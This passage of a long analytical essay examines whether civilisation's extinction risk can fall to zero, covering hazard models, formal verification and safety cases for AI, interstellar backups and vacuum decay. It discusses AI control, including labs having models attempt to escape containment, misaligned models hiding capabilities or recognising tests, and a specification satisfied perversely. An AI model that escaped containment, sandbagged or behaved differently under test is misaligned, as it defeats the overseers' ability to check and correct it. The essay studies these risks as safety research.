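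Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But he criticised Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version, in which consumption drove the risk, because he thinks the worst dangers come from technology itself. The 2024 model partly fixes this by letting technology raise the hazard directly, but it doesn't account for his point that protective technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. He adds that the world will probably spend less on safety than an ideal planner would, because each country would rather let the others pay.

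He also rejects a third argument, that settling other planets would end the danger, because the worst threats could follow the settlers. In a footnote, he sets aside a fourth argument, that an AI might end the time of perils by controlling civilisation and managing its risks. One commenter on Harris's summary complained that this omitted argument was the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another defended the omission, saying that the paper was already long enough and that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything for ever was unproven.

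Thorstad is right that a drop of this size needs an explanation, and neither wisdom nor wealth guarantees such a drop. But its size doesn't make it impossible. Smallpox killed about two million people a year in the late 1960s and has killed nobody since 1978, because vaccination eradicated it. Risk can fall by an enormous factor when a danger disappears. The difficulty is keeping the danger from coming back. Laboratories could now recreate smallpox, for example.

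### Not knowing the hazard

Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replies that Thorstad gives too much weight to models in which the yearly risk of extinction never changes. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If that rate were certain and constant, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Rendall thinks this is far too low, because we don't know the rate and have no reason to think it is fixed. Some suspected dangers may not exist, and others may pass. He thinks it is reasonable to put the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent.

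Uncertainty of this kind changes the mathematics. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Stern's rate is right for ever and a 10 per cent chance that the hazard soon falls to almost nothing. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then

0.9 × 0.999^10,000 + 0.1 ≈ 10%

which is more than 2,000 times the figure for Stern's rate alone. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the safe possibility, however unlikely it seems at the start.

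The weakness is that the calculation assumes this 10 per cent and returns almost the same figure. When a reader asked why Rendall chose 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, he answered that it was his subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5 was too low. Rendall does show that Thorstad's constant-risk figures are poor forecasts for anyone who is unsure about the future, but he doesn't give a reason to expect safety. Accepting the 10 per cent also means accepting a 90 per cent chance that the world is doomed.

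### Is extinction the default?

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, offers a reason why risk might never fall. In its thought experiment, a monster will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people pay an affordable price to stop it, and everybody has good evidence that the monster is real. The post predicts that humanity would still lose, because anyone who pays falls behind rivals who spend the money on growth, weapons or popularity. Natural selection could favour the cautious if disasters were frequent and mild, but the disasters that end civilisations are rare and severe. The post calls the result "extinctive pressure" and argues that it would persist even if every known danger disappeared.

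This argument gives a reason to expect too little spending on safety, but it doesn't show that no civilisation could ever spend enough. A country that pays for safety by consuming slightly less can invest as much as before and grow just as fast. Rivals can also agree to share the burden. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson gave the example of the worldwide phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That case was unusually easy, because scientists could measure the damage and industry found substitutes. Companies and governments that expect to profit from superintelligence would have to give up far more.

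The post also argues from our existence that we probably live near the edge of what is survivable, because universes that barely permit observers should greatly outnumber friendly ones. Hobson doubted that premise, and replied that being near the edge wouldn't show much danger anyway. For example, even if a slightly weaker nuclear force would have prevented stars from forming, nothing is weakening that force now.

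The most technical argument is that large swings can ruin most civilisations even while their average health improves. It represents a civilisation's health as a number that chance multiplies up or down in every period. Suppose this number rises by 50 per cent or falls by 40 per cent, with equal probability. The average across many civilisations grows by 5 per cent per period, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical civilisation has about as many bad periods as good ones. One of each multiplies its health by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its health shrinks by about 5 per cent per period.

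Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate of a single civilisation is the average logarithm of its shocks. If this average exists and is positive, the civilisation grows in the long run, however extreme the shocks are. It therefore does not follow, as the post claims, that fat-tailed shocks, in which extreme events are much more common than on a bell curve, make the penalty grow without limit and reduce the civilisation to zero. The post treats the penalty as something to subtract from the average logarithm, which already includes it.

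One huge shock could still kill a growing civilisation. But if the logarithm of its health rises steadily, the shock needed to kill it grows in proportion to time t. In the fat-tailed distributions the post discusses, the chance of a shock that large falls roughly as 1/t^α, where α (unrelated to the α in the economic model) measures how thin the tails are. When α is above 1, the hazard falls faster than 1/t, so the total hazard over all time is finite and the civilisation has some chance of surviving for ever. When α is 1 or less, the average logarithm doesn't exist and steady growth no longer provides this protection.

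The author admits that the argument seems to prove too much, since it would doom every species whatever it did. The post's more modest conclusion, that survival requires a strong corrective mechanism, is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a civilisation can build one. The author also thinks a superintelligence could escape the pressure, but this would help people only if they escaped with it.

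### When somebody can always build another

Hostile AI may not fit the time of perils. Rendall treats superintelligence largely as a transition risk. Either nobody can build it, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. He accepts that some risk could persist unless a benign superintelligence kept a permanent advantage over every competitor. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who commented on Harris's summary, expects the risk to recur in every century as long as AIs are much more capable than people.

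Monroe's view seems closer to the truth, because surviving one superintelligence doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build the next. The hazard can be written as

λ = b × h

where b is the number of new superintelligences built each year and h is the chance that any one of them destroys the civilisation. With one a year and a chance of one in a million each, the civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and about 0.005 per cent of lasting ten million. For permanent survival, b × h has to fall fast enough for its total to be finite. People would have to build fewer and fewer new machines, or each would have to be less likely to win than the one before.

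Growth, however, raises the total hazard, since a larger economy or more settlements means more AI builders. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which many separate actors could each use a technology that would end it. If the civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 600 years with a constant number of actors, increasing the number of actors by 1 per cent a year cuts the 600 years to about 190. If the number of AI builders grew by 1 per cent a year, the danger from each would have to fall by about 1 per cent a year to keep the total hazard constant.

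A civilisation might survive indefinitely if its defences improved quickly enough. Suppose that the first new superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, and that the chance for each later machine halves with every ten built. The civilisation would then have an 86 per cent chance of surviving every machine ever built. But the defenders would have to keep widening their lead forever, even as the attackers improved.

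A long record of harmless machines would give only limited reassurance. Suppose each new superintelligence has the same unknown chance of being deadly, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After n harmless machines, the chance that the next is deadly is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. This is the 1/t pattern again. The chance that the first n are all harmless is 1/(n + 1), which is 1 per cent for the first 99 and falls towards zero as n grows.

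The answer changes if we start with some confidence that the true chance of a machine being deadly is exactly zero. If that confidence is 10 per cent, the chance that all future machines are harmless is at least 10 per cent, however many are built. After 99 harmless machines, our confidence would rise to about 92 per cent. But the initial 10 per cent has to come from a reason to believe that a deadly superintelligence cannot be built, or that it could never win, because no record of past machines can supply it.

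## Whether hostile AI can be ruled out by proof

A mathematical proof that an AI design would never harm people might justify trusting it in a way that a record of harmless machines cannot. With such a proof, nobody would need to wait and see how the first thousand copies behaved. Computer scientists disagree about whether this is possible. Some think a theorem from the 1930s rules it out, while others think proof is the only safe way to build very powerful AI.

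### Programs that nobody can judge

In 1936 Alan Turing studied what is now called the halting problem, the question of whether a fixed procedure can always tell, for any program and input, if the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that hasn't stopped after a year might stop tomorrow. For example, a short program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

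Turing showed that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In a modern version of his argument, we suppose that a program called Judge always predicts this correctly. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Judge to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Judge predicts that it will stop, and stops if Judge predicts that it will run for ever. Judge is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

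Henry Rice generalised this result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program. For example, no procedure can always tell whether two programs would give the same answers. The theorem doesn't cover every property of a program. Anyone can count a program's lines, or check whether it stops within a thousand steps by running it.

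*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies this mathematics to AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) first circulated the paper as a preprint, and a journal published it in 2021. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
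3. The new program gets to the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms people if T stops and otherwise doesn't.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops, whatever T and I are.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

If a program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and harms people only after finding one, a procedure for detecting harmful programs would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether that program is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

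### What the theorem leaves open

The proof that containment is impossible depends on an unusually strict definition of containment. The control must block the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act the rest of the time. A control that blocked every action, or every action it couldn't prove safe, would never let harm through, but it would fail this definition because it would also block some harmless actions. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and never answers "don't know", but people could be safe without one.

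The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple imaginary computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. At the time, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with only five working states would ever stop. No general method exists for such questions, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Some six-state cases remain unsettled, and at least one depends on an unsolved problem in number theory.

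A real computer has finite memory, so if it receives no outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, somebody could therefore work out everything it will do. This is little help in practice, since even 1,000 bytes of memory have about 10^2,408 possible states.

A more useful answer is to write programs that are easy to judge. Suppose that a hospital lets an AI control a drug pump, but only through this short program:

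```
total = 0
repeat 10 times:
    dose = the AI's request, or 0 if none arrives within a minute
    if dose is at least 0 and total + dose is at most 50:
        release dose
        total = total + dose
```

The total starts at 0. In each round it either stays the same or rises to no more than 50, so it can never exceed 50. The program must also stop, because it has only ten rounds and each has a time limit. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, and it would hold even if the AI were a superintelligence trying to kill the patient. Omohundro's general answer to the halting problem, in a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, was that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design their own so that verification is possible.

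Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed this approach because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The objection is fair. The pump is safe because its AI can only request doses, and an AI that limited would not end poverty.

### Yampolskiy's wider claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than the theorem in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He has also argued that people cannot predict exactly what a machine cleverer than they are will do, since anyone who could predict its every decision would be as clever as the machine.

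An AI can be unpredictable in this way and still be proved safe. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. Similarly, the pump's designer does not know what doses the AI will request but knows the total will not exceed 50.

Yampolskiy's argument about control includes a paradox. An AI ordered to disobey can neither obey the order nor disobey it. This shows that no machine can follow every order, but people could accept one that failed only on orders like that. His example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop is more troubling. A completely obedient car stops in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one waits for a safe place, and one that tries to work out what the passenger wants might look for a toilet. A car that acts on its own view of the passenger's interests might drive to a gym. As the car gets better at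 looking after the passenger, the passenger has less say over where it goes. Even a proof that an AI would keep people safe might therefore show that they had lost control of it.

### Making the AI prove its case

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program of about 300 lines can check proofs in Metamath, a formal language that covers most of mathematics. However clever an AI is, it cannot construct a valid proof of something false. People could therefore ask an untrusted AI for a design and a proof that the design is safe, then have a simple, trusted machine check the proof.

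The plan has three stages. First, AI discovers useful knowledge and methods, probably with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Because the inner workings of these networks are so hard to analyse, AI then rewrites what they have learned as ordinary code that comes with a proof of safety. Finally, hardware makers build chips that run only code with such a proof. Several devices would have to fail before a terrorist could use AI to spread a virus, because the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof.

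Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof would be enough. If no proof exists that a finite computer has some safety property, then there must be some way to violate that property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The first claim is sound for an exact model of the computer. But a flaw may take longer than the age of the universe to find, so an attacker can't necessarily break a system that lacks a proof.

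Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods that can also guarantee a low probability of harm instead of none. Each method has three parts, which the drug pump can illustrate:

| Part | What it provides | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | How the drug spreads through the body and wears off |
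| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | The chance of a dangerous concentration in the blood stays below one in a million |
| Verifier | A check that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof that 50 units a day satisfies that limit |

The world model can list everything people might do without predicting exactly what they will do. The verifier then has to check each possibility. For the pump, this could mean proving that the dose is safe whether the patient eats nothing or a huge meal.

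Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The lowest-ranked option for the world model is to have none, and the stronger options include models that human experts have fully checked and models derived from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would describe everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone are inadequate, partly because an AI might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

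A proof that an AI is safe relies on a model of the world, which may be wrong, but the guarantee can be adjusted to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose each step is one minute and ε is one in a million. A year has about 525,600 minutes, so the guaranteed probability falls to 59 per cent after one year and to half a per cent after ten. The real system may do much better than this minimum, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

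Guarantees that cover a shorter period are easier to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited time and need fresh approval to continue, with a monitor that switches to a simple backup if the world model starts making wrong predictions. This should work well for a fault that develops slowly, but it would be less useful against an AI that needed only a brief lapse in these safeguards.

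### Where the proof meets the world

In the 2024 post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guarded against faults in the code, but could not show that the parachute would open or that no transistor would fail. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

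The drug pump has the same weakness. We proved that a number called "total" never exceeds 50, but the patient would still die if the valve stuck open or somebody loaded the wrong drug. Hardware can even undermine the software itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. One technique, Rowhammer, repeatedly reads the same row of memory until electrical interference changes the data in the next row.

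For many dangers, a complete world model is far beyond current science. Dickson gives the example of proving that a new virus is harmless. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and some diseases take years to develop. The model would also need data on the body's starting condition. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, or about 1,400 one-terabyte drives. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that a similar proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

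A reader of Dickson's post objected that Dickson was disputing a stronger claim than the researchers need. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires no simulation of the human body. Such a machine seems feasible and would stop someone who ordered smallpox, but it would not stop a superintelligence that had designed a new disease unless the specification also covered diseases that nobody had thought of.

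Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a dangerous AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI can become that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only one route well enough for it to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every route.

"Harm" is also very hard to define. A dose of 50 units may be safe for an adult but could kill a child. Another comment on the post explains why it is difficult to prove even software harmless. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that outsiders cannot break into it. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown fault in some database elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need to describe that database and every other system the program might affect.

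A cautious definition can avoid some of these problems by forbidding far more than necessary. But if the definition only roughly captures what people care about, a powerful AI may satisfy it in a way they would hate. For example, an AI required to keep every human heart beating could do so by keeping people unconscious in a warehouse.

Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a design doesn't guarantee that a particular machine matches it. A hospital can check the proof of the pump's design, but it also has to know that the pump by the bed follows that design and contains no hidden changes. He expects this to require thorough and continuous physical inspection. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell whether the proof describes the system they are using.

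### What people have verified

The best-known success is seL4, a small core for computer operating systems. By 2009 its developers had proved that about 8,700 lines of code did exactly what the specification required. The proof took roughly 20 person-years of work, and it holds only if the hardware works correctly. Chip designers use similar methods on parts of a processor, such as the circuits that divide numbers, but still test larger designs with random inputs.

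Proofs about neural networks cover narrower properties than whether an AI is hostile. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified some properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, built for a prototype system that stops aircraft from colliding. Later tools can handle much bigger networks, and are often used to show that tiny changes to a picture won't alter how a network labels it.

Researchers have also tried the extraction that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the method works for all numbers, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. There is also no perfect specification of "don't harm anyone", as there is of addition.

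Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that specialists expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a doctorate by 2026. In 2025, Harmonic's AI system solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with computer-checked proofs. This progress weakens the objection that verification takes too much labour. It helps much less with Dickson's main objections, which concern what to prove and whether the model matches the world. He thinks that only a superintelligence might overcome those, and that by then it would be too late.

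### Safety cases

Most engineers who build dangerous things have never proved them safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. A safety case has a main claim, which is divided into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

A safety case for the drug pump could include the proof that the total never exceeds 50. It would also need medical trials showing that 50 units is a safe dose, tests of the valve, and records showing that each pump matches the design. The proof gives certainty about one step, and the rest of the case gives evidence for the assumptions behind it. The whole case is weaker than a proof, but it covers much more of what could kill the patient.

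AI companies had begun to explore this standard by 2024, when Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for its future models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company accepted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

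Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes, keep records that agents cannot alter, and run monitors that can pause training automatically. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now trained its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the system that contains them.

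If those models fail to escape, that is useful evidence about models of similar ability, but poor evidence about a superintelligence, which might find a route that none of them could. A misaligned model might also hide what it can do. Aircraft engineers don't face this problem, since a wing cannot tell when someone is testing it. (OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise tests.)

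A safety case also leaves some risk, and a risk small enough for a careful regulator to approve in one training run adds up over thousands of runs.

### The next builder

Even a perfect proof that one AI is safe does not stop someone else from building an unsafe one. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave researchers access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week, and people can run such models on any hardware they can get. They therefore want worldwide standards under which powerful hardware won't run code that lacks a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that solving the technical problem isn't enough unless the whole world adopts the solution.

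One of Dickson's readers pointed out that a misaligned AI could build its own factories underground or off the planet, outside any protected system. Omohundro replied that this was "potentially huge". His safe world would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous.

Proving only some superintelligences safe would delay a catastrophe without preventing it. In the earlier example of one new superintelligence a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, a civilisation had a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. If 99 of every 100 machines came with a flawless proof of safety, it would have the same chance of lasting 100 million years, but still no chance of lasting for ever.

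Proofs about defences would do more for lasting safety than proofs about individual AIs, because they would also cover AIs that nobody has built yet. A proof that a lock opens only with the right key, for example, applies to any AI that tries to open it. But a civilisation would need such a proof for every way an AI could destroy it, including new diseases and self-replicating machines, and nobody can yet write an adequate world model for those cases. Without these proofs, the civilisation would have to stop everyone who could reach it from running an AI that had not been proved safe.

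## Whether spreading out makes a civilisation safe

A civilisation that cannot prove every AI safe or stop everyone from building unsafe ones might still survive disasters by living in many places. If a plague or an asteroid kills everyone on one planet, people on other planets survive and can resettle it. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) examines what would allow anything, even electronic data, to last for ever, and distinguishes "being many" from "being smart". Settling other worlds is a way of being many, and it works very well if a disaster in one settlement never affects the others.

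### How few copies are enough

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how many copies of itself a civilisation would need to survive indefinitely. Suppose it has N copies, which could be planets, space habitats or stored records that machines could rebuild it from. In each period, each copy independently has a probability µ of being destroyed, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. The civilisation ends only if all N copies are destroyed in the same period, which has probability µ^N.

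A fixed number of copies is not enough to last for ever. With 28 copies that each have an even chance of dying, the chance of losing them all is about one in 270 million per period. That is tiny, but it never falls, so the total hazard still grows without limit. The number of copies therefore has to grow, though very slow growth will do. If µ is 1/2 and the civilisation has 2 ln t copies after t periods, the chance of losing them all in period t is

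(1/2)^(2 ln t) = t^(−2 ln 2) ≈ t^(−1.39)

If a civilisation has 2 ln t copies after t periods, the chance of losing them all in a given period falls faster than 1/t. The sum of these chances over all periods is therefore finite, and the civilisation has a positive chance of lasting for ever. This requires about 28 copies after a million periods and 42 after a billion. With half as many, ln t, the chance of losing them all falls only as t^(−0.69), and extinction is certain in the long run.

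A civilisation has room for far more copies than this. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most as t³. Each copy needs some matter, so the number of copies can also grow at most as t³, which is still much faster than a logarithm.

The copies don't have to be completely independent either. Suppose that nine-tenths of them always survive or die together, perhaps because they orbit the same unstable star. By Sandberg and Armstrong's formula, 270 such copies would be as safe as 28 independent ones. A civilisation can also guard against faults in the system that finds and replaces dead copies by running several independent systems that repair one another.

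### One cause that reaches every copy

Having more copies doesn't protect against a single event that can destroy all of them, which is called a common-cause risk. If such an event has probability c in each period, the chance of surviving t periods is at most (1 − c)^t, which tends to zero as t grows, however many copies there are. The table adds a common-cause risk of one in a million to the earlier example.

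| Copies | Chance of losing them all in one period, independent deaths only | With the common-cause risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 510,000 |
| 28 | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 1 million |

Each new copy nearly halves the danger until there are about 20, after which adding more reduces it by almost nothing. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from common-cause risks, which threaten all the copies together. Their ultimate example is the decay of matter.

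A hostile superintelligence is a likely common cause of failure across settlements, because it can travel, copy itself and look for survivors. If every settlement ran the same software, an AI that found one flaw could attack them all by radio without travelling. Settlements could protect themselves by using different software and living in different ways, but they would then be more likely to disagree about what is worth building or destroying.

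### More settlements, more builders

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, argued that spreading out eventually makes things worse. His argument has three premises:

1. Some threats could end a civilisation that fills a galaxy.
2. Such a civilisation would contain many independent groups able to start one of these threats.
3. Small chances accumulate over enough groups and enough time, so one of the groups will eventually do it.

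He accepts that dispersal protects people from volcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, and that a galactic civilisation would outlast exploding stars. The threats that worry him spread by themselves. He suspects that the most likely culprit would be somebody who wanted to end suffering on an astronomical scale. For each threat he guessed whether it is possible and whether it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened. Three of his guesses matter most here:

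| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay (a change in the state of empty space) | 50% | 100% |

If these guesses were independent, the chance that at least one of the three threats is real would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 97.5 per cent. But the guesses about machines and superintelligence both depend on whether attackers can beat defenders across interstellar distances. If attackers can't, only the 50 per cent for vacuum decay remains, and that figure is doubtful too.

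Toby Ord, who commented on the post, had already said that extra settlements don't help against common-cause risks. He now added that settling more star systems "creates more and more opportunities for these to happen". A civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk each century. For the total to stay at 1 per cent a century, each system's risk would have to be one in 10 trillion.

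Ord illustrated the trade-off with invented numbers. In each century, every planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets, and survivors resettle any planet that dies. The risk of extinction per century is 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, then rises to 0.1 per cent with 1,000 planets and 63 per cent with a million. Different rates would change the best number of planets, but backups would still improve safety very quickly at first, while the danger of one planet destroying them all would keep growing with their number.

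A civilisation that expanded as fast as possible would therefore have to become safer at an extraordinary rate. Suppose that the number of settlements grows as t³ and that the hazard from each one falls as t^(−k). The total hazard is then proportional to

t³ × t^(−k) = t^(3 − k)

and its sum over all time is finite only if k is greater than 4. Each time the civilisation doubled its age, it would have eight times as many settlements, and the hazard from each would have to fall by more than a factor of 16. Such growth can't continue for ever, since distant galaxies are moving out of reach. But even a fixed number of settlements would face a severe requirement. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years with 100 billion systems, the risk from each system would have to average about one in 10^19 per century.

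Ord suggested that the premise about independent groups would be weaker if most settlements couldn't trigger a galactic disaster, because they contained only energy-collecting machines, or people who lived with simple technology or inside virtual worlds. He also doubted that population matters in the same way as the number of independent governments. He argued that the safety of a well-run star system doesn't depend on its most reckless citizen, even if the safety of a galaxy depends on its most reckless star system. This makes a large population less worrying, but it assumes that no citizen can act before their government notices.

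Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that the chances of disaster in different centuries aren't independent, because we don't know which threats are real. As with the uncertain hazard rates discussed earlier, this lowers the total risk. If there is a 25 per cent chance that a threat is real, the chance that it ever causes a disaster rises towards 25 per cent over endless centuries, not towards 100. Stone doubted that a galactic civilisation could ever be sure it was safe, and he may be right, but it could still be safe without knowing it.

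The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named Stone's idea the "vulnerable universe" hypothesis. By 2026 Stone was less certain, and his estimate of the chance that such threats are real and could end a galactic civilisation varied from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent.

### Whether anyone could destroy space itself

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a threat that no number of settlements could survive. The fields that fill all of space may not be in their lowest-energy state. They may instead be at a local low point, like a hollow partway down a hill, which physicists call a metastable or false vacuum. If a small region reached a lower state, it could form a bubble whose wall would soon expand at almost the speed of light. The laws of physics inside would be different, and the wall would destroy every atom it passed.

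The essay *Destroying the universe* (2026) compares this to opening a fizzy drink. Forming a gas bubble's surface takes energy, while forming its volume releases energy. Very small bubbles have a lot of surface for their volume, so they dissolve, but a bubble above a critical size keeps growing. In the same way, a tiny bubble of true vacuum would collapse, and only a rare fluctuation could produce one large enough to grow.

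Vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to happen naturally any time soon. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reported that it might come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but still in the very distant future. A civilisation's safety from vacuum decay therefore depends on whether somebody could trigger it.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 researchers with relevant expertise how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. Their answers averaged 46 per cent but varied widely. Seven gave between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, and many of these thought the Standard Model fails at the high energies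 involved. Six answered 50 per cent, often to say that nobody can know.

The researchers then assumed that the vacuum is metastable and estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, and five gave between 90 and 100 per cent. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, which must be a mistake if those counts are right, because five answers of at least 90 would make the average at least 22.5. The average means little anyway when the answers are so divided.

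Four of those who answered zero argued that if technology could trigger decay, something in the universe's long history would already have done so, perhaps in the heat just after the Big Bang. The five at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics permit. Stone found that persuasive, so his own guess was as high as 50 per cent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on his post, replied with a counterexample. The laws of physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

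*Destroying the universe* shows that the argument from history is also weaker than it looks. Cosmic rays have collided with far more energy than any accelerator on Earth can produce, so accelerators like today's are safe. But those collisions involved only two particles at a time. Triggering decay would probably require many particles in a precise arrangement that has never occurred naturally, so we can't infer from our survival what would happen if someone engineered that arrangement.

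The same requirement makes the engineering look close to impossible. In the best-understood case, the trigger would need less than a kilojoule, roughly enough to warm a cup of tea by one degree. But all of that energy has to be in Higgs bosons, particles of the field that gives other particles their mass, and they have to converge on a point from every side at once, as a single wave. Collisions between ordinary particles produce Higgs bosons only rarely and in the wrong state, so if a builder used billions of collisions, the debris would swamp the wave.

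Tiny black holes might be another way to trigger vacuum decay, but physicists disagree about whether they would make it easier. Particle collisions could create them, but the accelerator would have to be almost as long as the Milky Way's radius unless its electric fields were much stronger than those in current machines.

The essay puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90 per cent, and the chance that an advanced civilisation could destroy it on purpose at about 25 per cent. The second figure combines a 10 per cent chance of doing so through the Higgs field with a 16 per cent chance through some unknown effect of quantum gravity (1 − 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 24 per cent). The larger part, which the essay calls a guess, rests on physics that nobody has worked out. Still, there are specific reasons to doubt that anyone could trigger decay, and the main reason to think somebody could is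 a general faith in advanced technology. If 25 per cent is about right, spreading out has about a 75 per cent chance of being safe from this threat, and otherwise may be fatal.

### Attack and defence between the stars

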